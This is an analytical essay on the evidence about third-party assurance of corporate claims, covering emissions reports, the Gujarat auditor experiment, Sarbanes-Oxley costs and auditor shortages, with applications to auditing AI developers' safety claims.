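Assurance can improve reports on average even if some companies use it to hide inaccurate reporting. Gipper, Sampson and Shi (2026), in *Do Firms Manipulate Their Carbon Emissions Reporting?*, studied 896 public companies and 480 climate controversies (severe, widely publicised incidents of air pollution). In the four years after a controversy, companies tended to report lower emissions than a model of their production predicted. They also became more likely to obtain assurance, but it did not reduce the underreporting unless the company's board also provided oversight.

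The underreporting was concentrated among companies that had not sold polluting assets, invested in cleaner technology or developed green patents, which suggests that the lower figures after a scandal were mostly not the result of companies cleaning up. It was also greater at companies with complicated subsidiaries and at those that estimated their emissions instead of measuring them.

This may differ from the earlier results because auditors catch mistakes more easily than deliberate choices. An engineer who forgot to count a boiler has no reason to defend the omission. A manager who wants a lower total can choose a conversion factor or boundary that produces one, and the auditor may have no grounds to object if the criteria allow it. An AI developer whose agents had just caused an incident would also have reason to buy assurance and to define its claims in its own favor.

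Satellites provide a check on reported emissions that does not depend on the company's own data. *Emissions dissonance* (Lepere, Maso and colleagues, 2025) compared the emissions that 279 companies reported for 2022 with estimates from Climate Trace, a non-profit project that combines data from satellites and other sensors. Seventy-five companies had reported at least 20% less than the estimate. At the median company in this group, the gap was about two and a half times as large as the reported emissions. Thirty-five of the 75 said their sustainability reporting was audited.

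This shows that an audited report can be badly wrong, but not that assurance has no effect. Testing for an effect would require comparing the 35 out of 75 with the share of audited companies among the other 204. Some of the auditors may not have checked emissions at all. Climate Trace's figures are also partly modelled, and it publishes no margin of error for oil and gas sites.

Most of the 75 were energy companies, and leaking methane probably explains much of the gap. If a company calculates its emissions from the fuel it uses, an auditor can confirm the invoices and the arithmetic without learning about a leaking valve. The published figure then meets the reporting criteria but misstates the company's actual emissions.

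### What corrections reveal

A restatement is a company's correction of a figure from an earlier report. Restatements seem to be common. 74% of S&P 500 companies had revised their emissions data, according to a Harvard study cited by OneStop ESG. The number of restatements depends on how many errors a company finds as well as how many it makes, so more restatements don't necessarily mean less accurate reporting. Suppose two companies each make ten errors. One has no auditor and finds and corrects one error, while the other has an auditor who finds six, which the company then corrects. The second company has published more corrections, but its record is more accurate.

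In *Corporate social responsibility assurance and reporting quality* (2018), Ballou and co-authors found that assured reports were more likely to contain restatements, and took this as a sign that auditors were uncovering errors. In *Creating Legitimacy for Sustainability Assurance Practices* (2019), Michelon, Patten and Romi considered whether restatements might instead be a way to make the auditor's work look worthwhile, even if the corrections hardly matter to readers.

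Companies can also be selective about which corrections they make. Suppose the cement maker buys a plant that emits one million tonnes a year. Its total rises from four million to five million, an apparent 25% increase unless it also adds the plant to last year's figure. If it instead sells a plant of that size, its total falls to three million, an apparent 25% cut unless it removes the plant from last year's figure. Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a widely used set of accounting rules, it should restate the earlier figure in both cases. Gipper and colleagues found that the same company was more likely to restate in years when it had a merger and less likely to in years when it sold a business. Even if each restatement is correct, this selectivity makes the trend look better than it was.

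Sánchez-Sancho, Martínez-Ferrero and Perote-Peña (2023), in *Managerial capture of sustainability assurance*, treated later restatements as a sign that the original report had been unreliable. They used software that scores language for optimism and certainty to look for signs that managers had influenced the assurance of such reports. They concluded that some managers use assurance to make a report look legitimate without making it more credible. Investors appeared to notice, because companies paid more for capital when managers seemed to have influenced the assurance and less when they did not.

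These measures of accuracy are indirect. An auditor may write confidently because the report is good, and a restatement may be a sign of careful checking. If the market result is right, investors are harder to mislead than the critical version of the sceptical case suggests. Members of the public may be easier to mislead than investors.

### Checking the wrong things

An accurate figure is of little use unless it is *material*, meaning important enough to affect readers' decisions. Which items are material differs between industries. *Is ESG Assurance a Genuine Signal of Sustainability?* (2025) covers 598 companies in the STOXX Europe 600 index between 2017 and 2022. It uses a published map of the issues that are financially important in each of 77 industries. For each company, it calculates the share of material items that had assurance and the share of immaterial items that did.

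For example, an AI developer might publish four claims about dangerous capabilities and six about its offices. If an auditor checked only the office claims, the developer could truthfully say that most of the claims in its report had been checked. Its score would be 100% for immaterial items and zero for material ones.

After adjustments for industry, size and other characteristics, the estimates imply that a company with all its material items assured would have nearly five times as many green patents as one with none of them assured, while a company with all its immaterial items assured would have about half as many as one with none of those assured. Companies with more immaterial items assured also emitted more carbon and used more energy and water for their size.

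The environmental results for material items are weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract says that companies with more of these items assured used fewer resources, but most of the differences were not statistically significant, and having more of them assured had no clear link with carbon emissions.

Investors seemed to distinguish somewhat between assurance of material and immaterial items. Companies with more material items assured had more institutional investors, while assurance of immaterial items made no clear difference. Investors committed to responsible investment held smaller stakes in companies with more immaterial items assured. Analysts made more accurate profit forecasts for companies with assurance, whichever items the auditor had checked.

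None of these outcomes shows whether the reported figures were true. Green patents show that a company is developing cleaner technology, and a company that takes emissions seriously may both do that and have its emissions figures checked. Companies rarely changed which items were assured, so the results mostly compare different companies rather than the same company over time. The paper presents its main findings as correlations.

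The findings show why readers need to know the scope of assurance. Having an auditor no longer predicted green patents once the paper accounted for which items were assured. Readers can learn something from what a company chose to have checked. If a regulator or large customer set the scope instead, readers would lose that information but gain a check on the items that matter.

### The Gujarat experiment

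Companies also usually choose and pay their auditors. In UW News' *The growing trend of environmental, social and governance assurances in corporate America* (2024), Shi says there are discussions about the independence of the engineering and consulting firms that provide most American sustainability assurance. He also says it is still an open question which auditors do better work. To test whether having companies choose and pay their auditors distorts reports, researchers would have to change the arrangement for some companies and then check all the companies' reports against the facts.

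Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues did this with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, a court order had required highly polluting plants there to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited in three seasons to measure pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, then reported to the plant and the regulator.

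An auditor who filed false reports could lose certification, and an audit firm could work for the same plant for only three years in a row. Even so, many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but taking and analysing all the samples at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000.

The experiment included 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left about half under the old system and randomly assigned the others to a reformed one for 2009 and 2010. The reform changed four things:

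- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant could not replace it.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these *back-checks* but not when they would happen.
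- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the engineers made unannounced back-checks at plants under the old system. Auditors at those plants had reported 93% of readings for particles in chimney gas as within the legal limit, with 73% in the narrow band just below it. The engineers found 59% of readings over the limit and 19% in that band.

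The table gives approximate results for all pollutants, calculated from the estimates of Duflo and colleagues.

| Readings within the legal limit | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. About three in ten plants submitted no audit report in a typical year, but adjusting for this reduced the improvement only from 23 to 19 percentage points.

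These figures also show how far the auditors' reports could be trusted, assuming auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation. Under the old system, a reading that an auditor reported as compliant had about a 66% chance of being so, only 10 points above the share of all readings that the back-checks found compliant. Under the reformed system, the chance was about 92%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant in the reformed system than at a plant in the old one. This suggests that the reform changed how auditors behaved rather than just attracting more honest ones.

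Plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the reformed system was 0.21 standard deviations lower. The fall was mainly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. It was about half as large when the researchers limited the influence of the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator's penalties explain this pattern, since it rarely closed plants that were slightly over the limit but often cut off power to those more than ten times over it.

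Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated benefits of $7,300 per plant from lower pollution, against extra costs of $1,300, but they stress that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

This is the strongest evidence against the auditee-pays model, but it does not show what would happen if only the payer changed. The researchers introduced the reforms as a package and think the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could simply keep a higher fee or return it to the plant as a kickback. With back-checks but no random assignment, auditors would still gain from a reputation for leniency. Reported pollution jumped at plants in the reformed system when the accuracy bonuses began, which is some separate evidence for accuracy pay, but that comparison was not randomised.

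Local conditions probably helped too. 3ie, which funds evaluations of development projects and supported this one, points to the regulator's involvement from the start and broad agreement, even among industries and auditors, that the old system did not work. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the engineers could eventually have colluded with the auditors.

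### What carries over to AI safety claims

Random assignment and central payment do not require a physical measurement. They would stop an AI developer from rewarding a lenient auditor with more work, which is also the aim of proposals to pool payments for AI evaluators. A fixed fee is harder to set for AI audits than it was in Gujarat. The regulator there had a price list for pollution samples, but no such list exists for judging whether a developer's risk report is sound.

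Back-checks should work well for the claim that every agent session produced a log. A second auditor could examine the same sessions and look for agents that the first auditor missed. This may be easier than back-checking pollution in Gujarat, which could change between the two visits, because stored logs can stay the same if the developer protects them from editing.

The second auditor could rerun some of the tests reported in a system card. The developer would have to keep the exact model version and test settings, and the auditors would have to agree in advance how much random variation to allow. But rerunning a badly designed test would only confirm its result, just as a second check of the cement maker's fuel invoices would miss the same emissions.

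A claim that the overall risk is low is much harder for a second expert to check. If one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and the second puts it at 1 in 50, both may have been honest and careful. The second expert can still find missing evidence or a mistake in the argument, but has no true figure to compare the first estimate with. Paying auditors for agreement in such cases would be harmful, because each would earn more by guessing what the other would write.

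Planted errors could partly replace the missing measurement. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012) in which someone secretly changes a condition at random and checks whether the person responsible for monitoring reports it. For an AI audit, a trusted third party could switch off logging for a few harmless sessions or insert a known flaw into a practice risk report. Auditors could earn a bonus for finding the gap or flaw. This would show how well they catch the kinds of error someone thought to plant, but not whether they would notice an unfamiliar danger.

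Of the Gujarat findings, the effect on conduct may be the least likely to apply to AI developers. The dirtiest plants reduced their pollution when accurate reports exposed them to a regulator that could cut off their power. An AI developer that publishes a voluntary disclosure has an equally strong reason to change only if a customer, insurer or government is willing to act on a bad report.

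## What assurance costs and who bears it

Published estimates of assurance costs often include the cost of producing the report. A cement maker, for example, has to read its meters and collect its fuel invoices whether or not an auditor checks them. Assurance adds only the auditor's fee, extra staff work, and the costs of delay and exposure.

### What the official estimates include

In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule requiring listed companies to disclose climate risks. Larger companies would also have had to report their emissions, if these were important to investors, and have the figures assured. The SEC's *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) puts the cost at from less than $197,000 to more than $739,000 a year per company, averaged over ten years. But that range covers the whole rule, including disclosures about climate risks,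 storm losses and emissions targets, so it is a poor guide to what an auditor would charge.

The estimated cost of emissions disclosure alone is $151,000 in the first year and $67,000 in each later year, an average of about $75,000 a year over ten years. Many companies already bear much of this cost. About 55% of companies in the largest category published emissions figures for 2023, so their main new expense might have been the auditor.

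The rule has never taken effect. The SEC put it on hold in April 2024 after opponents sued, stopped defending it in March 2025, and proposed in 2026 to repeal it, taking comments until 3 August. The SEC estimates that repeal would save companies $4.9 billion a year. That estimate compares repeal with having the rule in force, so most of the saving is money that companies have not yet had to spend.

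The SEC's cost estimates are largely the same as in 2024, apart from inflation. In 2024 a majority of commissioners thought the information justified the cost, but the present commission thinks all shareholders would be paying for information that only some want. Environmental groups disagree, according to AP's *SEC moves to repeal rule that requires companies to report greenhouse gas* (2026), and argue that investors would lose data they need to judge financial risks.

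In February 2026 the European Union also scaled back its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, removing about 80% of the companies previously covered and postponing parts of the law. A company that drops out avoids the costs of both compulsory reporting and compulsory assurance, so its total saving would be more than it would have paid an auditor.

Casey and Grenier give a more useful figure for the fee alone, 5% to 10% of the financial audit fee, but it is one accounting partner's rule of thumb.

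### Moving from limited to reasonable assurance

The American rule would have introduced assurance gradually. According to AICPA and CAQ's *SEC Climate Rule Summary* (2024), companies that had to report emissions would have needed limited assurance three years after reporting began, and the largest would have needed reasonable assurance four years after that. This would have given them time to find gaps in their records before paying an auditor to test those records thoroughly.

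Financial accounts give a rough idea of how much more reasonable assurance costs than limited assurance. Minnis's figures for private companies imply that an audit costs about 1.7 to 3.3 times as much as a review. If the same ratio applied to a sustainability report, a company paying $200,000 for limited assurance would pay roughly $330,000 to $670,000 for reasonable assurance.

The ratio may differ for safety claims. For the monitoring claim, a developer that already keeps a separate list of its AI agents would pay mainly for the auditor's extra hours, while one that has to build the list could spend more on building it than on the audit.

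### The experience with Sarbanes-Oxley

The longest-running American debate about the cost of assurance concerns the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. The act requires managers of public companies to assess their internal controls over financial reporting, the procedures meant to prevent errors and fraud in the accounts. At larger companies, an auditor must also give an opinion on those controls. Although this assurance is compulsory, it shows how costs change when auditors start checking something new.

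The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tried to isolate the cost of the auditor's opinion. Its *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) examines 98 companies that lost their exemption from the requirement to obtain one between 2019 and 2023. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year they lost the exemption. Fees had already risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, partly because some companies paid auditors to test their controls early. After adjusting for revenue, GAO found that companies subject to the requirement paid 19% more than exempt ones. It warns that the sample does not represent all public companies.

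The companies' own spending is larger but harder to interpret. In a 2023 survey by the consulting firm Protiviti, companies with revenue between $1 billion and $10 billion spent an average of $1 million to $1.3 million on internal compliance work. Much of that would remain without the auditor's opinion, because even exempt companies must assess their own controls. A more useful comparison comes from an exempt biotechnology company, which told GAO that it expected losing its exemption to raise its audit fee by $500,000, to $1 million, and its internal costs by $400,000, some of it a one-time expense.

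Costs were higher when the requirement was new. One study that GAO reviewed estimated that audit fees rose by more than 50% at companies that became subject to it between 2004 and 2007, compared with about 8% at companies already subject. In 2007 the board that sets American audit standards replaced its original standard with one that dropped procedures it considered unnecessary. Christopher Cox, then SEC chairman, told Congress that the new standard and new guidance for managers would lower costs for small companies, according to Accounting Today's *SEC's Cox 404 Costs Will Go Down But No More Delays*.

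By 2013, GAO had reported that costs had fallen since 2004 for companies of every size. The revised standard probably helped, but companies and auditors had also become better at the work. The drop from 50% to 13% doesn't measure the revision's effect either, because the two figures come from different companies and methods.

Protiviti found that internal costs stayed fairly flat between 2016 and 2023, and audit fees in GAO's sample hardly changed between 2019 and 2023. But an audit committee member at one company said its auditor spent 8,000 hours testing controls in 2024, up from 3,000 in 2012, and its audit fee had risen from about $900,000 to $3 million. The member blamed audit inspectors for demanding more documentation. Officials at the standards board replied that neither the standard nor their approach to inspections had changed.

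An AI developer's assurance costs will probably fall over time, but the 13% increase is a poor guide to what it would pay at first, because the auditors in GAO's sample already knew the companies and were checking their accounts. The auditor of a new safety claim would have to learn how the developer's systems work and agree on the criteria before testing anything.

### Why small companies pay proportionally more

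Some assurance costs hardly depend on the size of the company. Writing criteria for a monitoring claim takes about as long for 100 agents as for 100,000. If assurance costs $2 million a year, that is 0.004% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue and 10% for one with $20 million.

Costs grow with company size, but more slowly than revenue. In Protiviti's data, companies with more than $10 billion in revenue spent about $1.8 million on internal compliance, less than 0.02% of revenue. A company with $1 billion in revenue that spent $1 million would be paying 0.1%. Audit fees show a similar pattern. Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms* cites an early GAO report in which companies with a market value of up to $75 million paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents for companies worth more than $1 billion. Accountants at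 some smaller companies spent up to 90% of their time on compliance.

Congress responded by exempting small companies from the auditor's opinion. In 2010, after several delays, it permanently exempted those with less than $75 million of publicly held shares, and in 2012 it gave many newly listed companies up to five years without the opinion. SEC data for 2014 to 2016 suggest that this may have made accounts less reliable, since 4% of these newer companies made a material correction each year, compared with 2.7% of mid-sized companies that needed the opinion. However, the rate at other exempt companies was only 2.5%, so young companies may simply make more mistakes.

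An exemption also doesn't protect a small company from its customers' demands. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, told the SEC that the climate rule would have put indirect pressure on private companies through supply chains, financing, assurance and contracts. A large manufacturer that needs assured emissions figures may ask its suppliers for them, and an AI developer might ask a small contractor to prove that it logs its agents' activity.

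### How large the benefit would have to be

The table compares the benefits that two invented companies would need to recover $2 million a year. Any one of the benefits would be enough on its own. The large company has $50 billion in revenue and $20 billion of debt, while the small one has $20 million in revenue and $8 million of debt.

| Benefit that would cover $2 million a year | Large company | Small company |
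|---|---|---|
| Increase in sales, if 20% of extra sales is profit | 0.02% | 50% |
| Fall in the interest rate on all debt | 0.01 percentage points | 25 percentage points |
| Fall in the yearly chance of an accident that would cost the company a year's revenue | 0.004 percentage points | 10 percentage points |

The large company could easily recover the cost with a 0.02% increase in sales, which would be too small to distinguish from ordinary year-to-year changes. The small company would need an implausibly large benefit. Even if its interest rate fell by 0.64 percentage points, the reduction Minnis estimated for audited private companies, it would save only about $51,000 a year, enough to justify a check at that price but not one that costs $2 million.

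Revenue can be a misleading measure of what an AI developer can afford, because a young company may sell very little while raising billions from investors. For a developer with $20 million in revenue and $2 billion in the bank, assurance costing $2 million would equal 10% of its revenue but 0.1% of its cash. Its investors could afford that, though they might prefer to spend the money on computing.

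The calculation also changes when an accident would harm people outside the company. If it would cause them $1 billion of damage, assurance that lowers its yearly chance by 0.2 percentage points is worth $2 million a year, whichever company causes it. But a company worth $50 million can lose at most $50 million, so it has little financial reason to pay for most of that protection. Exempting small AI developers from assurance because of its cost could therefore leave out some that could do great harm.

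If each company instead paid 0.01% of its revenue into a shared fund, the large one would contribute $5 million and the small one $2,000, enough to audit both at $2 million each. The large company would be paying for almost all of its small rival's audit. It might still agree if an accident at the rival would damage the whole industry, but it would have good reason to argue about the rate.

### How managers weigh the cost

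Alkhataybeh, Hadid and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability Reporting and External Assurance*, asked managers at UK listed companies to rate the benefits and costs of assurance on seven-point scales. The researchers contacted 1,056 companies in April 2020 and received usable answers from 105, of which 42 had bought assurance. The ratings show how expensive managers thought assurance was, but not what it cost in pounds.

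Companies were more likely to have assurance if their managers saw large benefits and less likely if they saw high costs. The link with benefits (0.37, where zero means no link) was stronger than the link with costs (−0.21). Managers saw greater benefits when they considered assurers independent and when their company faced strong competition. They saw smaller benefits when the company followed global reporting guidelines, perhaps because they thought the guidelines already made the report credible. This seems inconsistent with the American finding that adopting a reporting framework led companies to buy assurance.

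When Alkhataybeh and colleagues accounted for whether large investors wanted assurance, the links with benefits and costs shrank to 0.10 and −0.08, neither clearly different from zero, while the link with investor demand was 0.55. They conclude that a request from powerful investors can override a manager's own view of the costs and benefits.

That conclusion is plausible, but pleasing large investors is a benefit of assurance, and managers who reported more investor demand tended to see larger benefits. With only 105 companies, the study can't easily separate investor demand from perceived benefits. Managers who had already bought assurance may also have described it more favourably to justify their decision.

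Investors who demand assurance can gain from it even when the company as a whole does not. A pension fund that owns 5% of a company effectively pays $10,000 of a $200,000 assurance fee, and the other shareholders pay the rest. If the assurance saves the fund $20,000 in research, the fund gains even if nobody else reads the report. The company as a whole gains only if the combined benefits to all its shareholders exceed the full $200,000.

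Assurance may also change a company's other spending. Rudolf's (2023) doctoral thesis at the University of Hamburg, *Empirical Evidence on Internal and External Managerial Decision Making in Sustainable Finance*, uses interviews and company data to study this. It examines cost asymmetry, the tendency of companies to add staff and equipment when sales rise but cut them more slowly when sales fall. An auditor's questions could reveal idle equipment that managers then sell, which would offset part of the fee. But a company might also hire permanent staff to improve its data and keep paying them through a downturn. Auditors' fees alone would not capture either effect.

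### The costs for AI developers

AI developers publish little about what outside reviews cost them. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, takes no payment from developers for its assessments, so they have no market price. Donors pay METR's researchers, and the developer has to provide access and answer questions. If every developer wants regular assurance, donations may not cover the work, and a shortage of qualified assessors could raise fees and create queues.

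The staff time an audit takes may burden a developer beyond its monetary cost. If ten engineers each spend four weeks helping an auditor, the developer loses 40 weeks of work. The engineers who can explain the monitoring system probably also maintain it, so an audit could delay the repairs it recommends. GAO notes that companies' records may not fully capture the time staff spend answering auditors and finding documents, so even a developer that tracked its costs might underestimate the cost of staff time.

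Secure access has a large fixed cost. The developer has to vet the auditors, give them protected accounts or machines, and prevent them from seeing secrets they don't need. The developer can reuse much of this work for the next auditor. Computing costs depend more on the claim being checked. Checking that logs exist needs little computing, while rerunning the tests in a system card means running the model again, perhaps many times if its answers vary.

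The cost of legal exposure is the hardest to estimate. The SEC argues that companies afraid of lawsuits over its climate rule would overwhelm investors with trivial information. A company making voluntary disclosures can protect itself more easily by publishing fewer claims. Its readers then bear part of the burden, because they learn less than they did before anyone proposed an audit.

A delayed release could cost more than all the other costs combined. Suppose a new model would earn $5 million a day more than the one it replaces. Waiting two weeks for an auditor would cost the developer $70 million in revenue, 35 times the $2 million in the earlier example. The developer might recover some of this later if its customers waited, but not if they moved to a rival. The delay would also hurt customers who needed the new model, but people whom a flaw could have harmed would benefit if the auditor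 found it in time.

Developers can avoid much of the cost of delaying releases by choosing when each claim is checked. For example, an auditor can examine the logs from January to June in July without holding back any model. But checks of claims about a new model's dangers must finish before its release to protect the first people who use it. The auditor could shorten this wait by reviewing the developer's test methods in advance, but would still have to check the new results in the final days.

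## How a shortage of qualified auditors changes the answer

A developer can have a new model's results checked in the final days before release only if a qualified auditor is free. Thousands of accountants and engineers can check an emissions report, but far fewer people can judge whether an AI developer's safety tests are sound. When companies want more checking than qualified auditors can supply, fees rise, companies wait longer, each check becomes less thorough, or less qualified people do the work.

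### When demand is twice the supply

Suppose ten AI developers each want three reviews a year, one for each new model, and a review takes a team of auditors four months. The 30 reviews would take 120 team-months. Five qualified teams can supply only 60 team-months a year, enough for 15 reviews.

If the teams raise their fees until half the demand disappears, the reviews go to the developers with the most money or the most insistent customers. Those developers may not be the ones with the most dangerous models. High fees should eventually attract new auditors, but if training takes years, the five teams may at first hire each other's staff.

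If fees stay the same and the teams work through requests in order, 15 reviews will be waiting at the end of the first year. Clearing them would take all five teams another 12 months. If a developer joins the queue at that point and releases a model every four months, it will have replaced its model three times before the review begins. After two years, the wait will be 24 months.

The teams could instead spend two months on each review and finish all 30. The loss depends on what they leave out. If an auditor needs most of those two months to learn how a developer's systems work, a half-length review may include hardly any testing.

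The last option is to let five less experienced teams do the other half of the work.

### What a lower entry standard does to a pass

In the earlier example, 60 of 100 claims were true. When auditors passed half of the false claims, 75% of the claims that passed were true. If auditors pass only a tenth of the false claims, 64 claims pass and about 94% of them are true.

Suppose strict teams, which miss a tenth of false claims, have time for only 50 of the 100. New teams, which miss half of them, could take the other 50.

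| How the 100 claims are handled | False claims caught, out of 40 | Average value of a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Strict teams check all of them | 36 | 9.4 |
| Strict teams check 50 at random, nobody checks the rest | 18 | 9.4 |
| New teams check the other 50, with claims assigned at random | 28 | 8.3 |
| New teams check the other 50, and dishonest companies all choose them | 20 | 7.5 |

If auditors are assigned at random, the new teams catch ten more false claims but make every pass a little less informative. If companies choose their own auditors, the new teams add almost nothing. All 40 dishonest companies go to the new teams and 20 of them pass. Readers who can't tell the two kinds of auditor apart should then trust a pass no more than if every auditor were weak. Publishing each team's accuracy record would help, because readers could discount passes from the weaker teams.

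A less obvious drawback of keeping the standard high is that buyers have less reason to distrust an unchecked claim. When every company could get a check, the lack of one was a good reason for distrust. In a shortage, many honest companies are unchecked too, and a dishonest one can say that it is waiting its turn. If the strict teams pick 50 claims at random, each of the others is still worth 6, so a dishonest company that isn't picked does as well as it did before there were any auditors.

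### Whether scarce auditors are more independent

An auditor with a long queue of clients can risk offending one. In the example, each of the five teams could lose a developer as a client and replace it the same week. This is an advantage over the auditors in Gujarat, who competed for plants and gained work by being lenient.

But an auditor of AI models needs access from developers as well as fees. It has to see new models and safety systems to stay expert, and only a few companies have them. A team that loses access to two of ten developers still has plenty of work, but it knows less about the systems it will have to judge next year. Evaluators described this problem when they told Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan that they wanted developers to let them back in. A rule giving auditors access that a developer can't withdraw would let them benefit from scarcity without relying on developers' goodwill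 to stay expert.

Scarcity also makes bad auditors harder to remove. If one of the five teams turned out to be careless, disqualifying it would remove a fifth of the supply, and every developer waiting for an audit would have a reason to object.

### When every auditor misses the same fault

Suppose all ten developers have the same fault in their monitoring, and each of the five teams has a 10% chance of missing it. If the teams use unrelated methods, the chance that all five miss it is 1 in 100,000. If they all use the same method, and there is a 10% chance that this method can't detect the fault, that chance rises to 1 in 10.

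A reader of any single report would see no difference, since each report is wrong 10% of the time in both cases. The danger appears only across the industry, where ten clean reports may provide no more evidence than one. This risk is especially high in a small profession, because its members tend to train together and borrow each other's tests. Common criteria make reports easier to compare, but requiring a common method as well increases the risk. Having a second team repeat some of the work using a different method would reduce it, but would also use up scarce team-months.

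### Medical devices

In the European Union, makers of all but the simplest medical devices need a certificate from a notified body before selling them. Notified bodies are mostly private organisations approved by national authorities, and the maker chooses and pays one. The EU tightened its rules after a scandal in which a French company with a quality certificate from a German notified body sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone. The new Medical Device Regulation applied from May 2021 and required every notified body to qualify again.

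The EU therefore raised the entry standard while giving the bodies more to do. *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), by the bodies' European association, Team-NB, counts 18 approved bodies in 2020 and 42 in 2023. By February 2026 there were 53, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026). Makers had by then filed 32,898 applications under the new regulation, and the bodies had issued 18,010 certificates. The difference overstates the backlog because some applications were refused or withdrawn, but it can also understate it because one application can lead to several certificates.

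The shortage led to longer waits. Of the bodies that had issued certificates for a maker's quality system, 62% said a new one took 13 to 18 months from signing the contract. Certificates that also covered the product took longer, with 31% of bodies reporting 19 to 24 months and another 10% more than two years. In 2023 the EU postponed the deadline for older devices to meet its new rules from May 2024 to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk. In the meantime, patients have had to rely on checks made under the old rules, which the EU had found too weak.

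More reviewers would shorten only part of the wait for a certificate. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications* reports that, in a 2025 survey, 58% of the time a certificate took was spent with the manufacturer and 42% with the notified body. In a 15-month process, the body would have the file for just over six months, so doubling its speed would save about three. The Austrian National Public Health Institute found that only 14 of 52 bodies considered more than half of the submissions they received complete. Bodies attributed 30 refusals to their own lack of resources, 131 to incomplete applications, and 156 to devices they were not approved to certify. The last group can also reflect a shortage if few bodies cover that type of device.

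RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* describes progress as slowing because the total number of certificates held by Team-NB's members doubled in 2024 but rose by only 45% in 2025. The number of certificates added fell only slightly, from about 5,600 to about 5,200. The article also cites a study for the European Commission in which more than half of device companies had cut their product ranges to cope with complex rules. Strict checking therefore also took away products that some patients might have used.

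The work is also less spread out than one might assume from the number of bodies. Two of the 41 in Team-NB's survey had each issued more than 1,000 certificates, while half had issued 68 or fewer. If either of the two largest routinely missed a certain kind of problem, a great many devices could be affected.

A certificate issued under the new rules probably deserves more trust than an old one, but these surveys count certificates and months and don't measure safety or trust.

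### Cybersecurity at American defence contractors

Since the 2010s, the US Department of Defense has required suppliers that handle sensitive data known as controlled unclassified information to meet 110 security requirements. In 2019 its inspector general found that contractors did not apply them consistently. The department responded in 2020 with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it simplified in 2024. According to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), companies with less sensitive data assess themselves under the simplified version, while most of those with defence-related controlled information need an outside assessment every three years. A non-profit, the Cyber AB, accredits the private organisations that carry out these assessments.

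GAO found that the department had not documented how it would cope if there were too few assessors. Officials said they could issue waivers. GAO replied that waivers would not fix the shortage and that using many of them could defeat the purpose of verifying contractors.

The shortage of assessors looked alarming. *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout* (Smith, 2026) reports that about 80,000 companies need this level of certification and that 92 assessor organisations were authorised in December 2025, or roughly one for every 870 companies. A few months later, ExecutiveGov counted 103 and quoted an industry executive's estimate that about 1% of the companies had their certificates.

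Yet the assessors were working well below capacity. ISI Defense's *CMMC Bottleneck* says that assessors completed 125 certifications in February 2026 and could have done 1,496. Summit 7's *There Are Enough CMMC Assessors, Contractors Just Aren’t Ready* reports 279 in June, for a total of 1,717. It attributes the low numbers to contractors who had not put the required security in place. Both companies sell compliance services.

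Both sides can be right, because contractors were getting ready too slowly to expose the shortage of assessors, as a firm deadline would have done. At the June pace, certifying the remaining 78,000 or so companies would take more than 23 years, and adding assessors wouldn't shorten that if contractors weren't ready. But if all the contractors had been ready at once, the first round would still have taken about four and a half years, even at the claimed capacity of 1,496 assessments a month. That capacity is also too low for the long term, since certificates last three years and 80,000 companies would need about 2,200 assessments a month.

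Some assessors already appeared to have queues. In UCF Incubator's *CMMC readiness gap delays certification for 50 percent of defense contractors*, assessors say companies turned away as unprepared often wait six to twelve months for another slot. That is hard to reconcile with assessors working at 8% of capacity, unless the best-known ones had long queues while others sat idle.

The legal commentary *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting heightening compliance risks* reports that a department audit found weaknesses in how the programme authorised assessors. It warns that a contractor relying on a badly vetted assessor could face a claim for defrauding the government. Companies that paid for a check in good faith would then bear some of the cost of poor vetting.

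Price caused the most political trouble. In 2021 the department estimated that an assessment would cost $4,042 to $117,768, depending on its type. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* gives much higher estimates from the federal Small Business Administration, of $593,800 per certification for small companies that need an outside assessor and $388,600 for those that can assess themselves. The two groups may differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that about two-thirds of the cost of a certification with an outside assessor comes from meeting and documenting the requirements, which contractors already had to meet. A five-person company told Congress it had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, the assessor and any repairs, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*.

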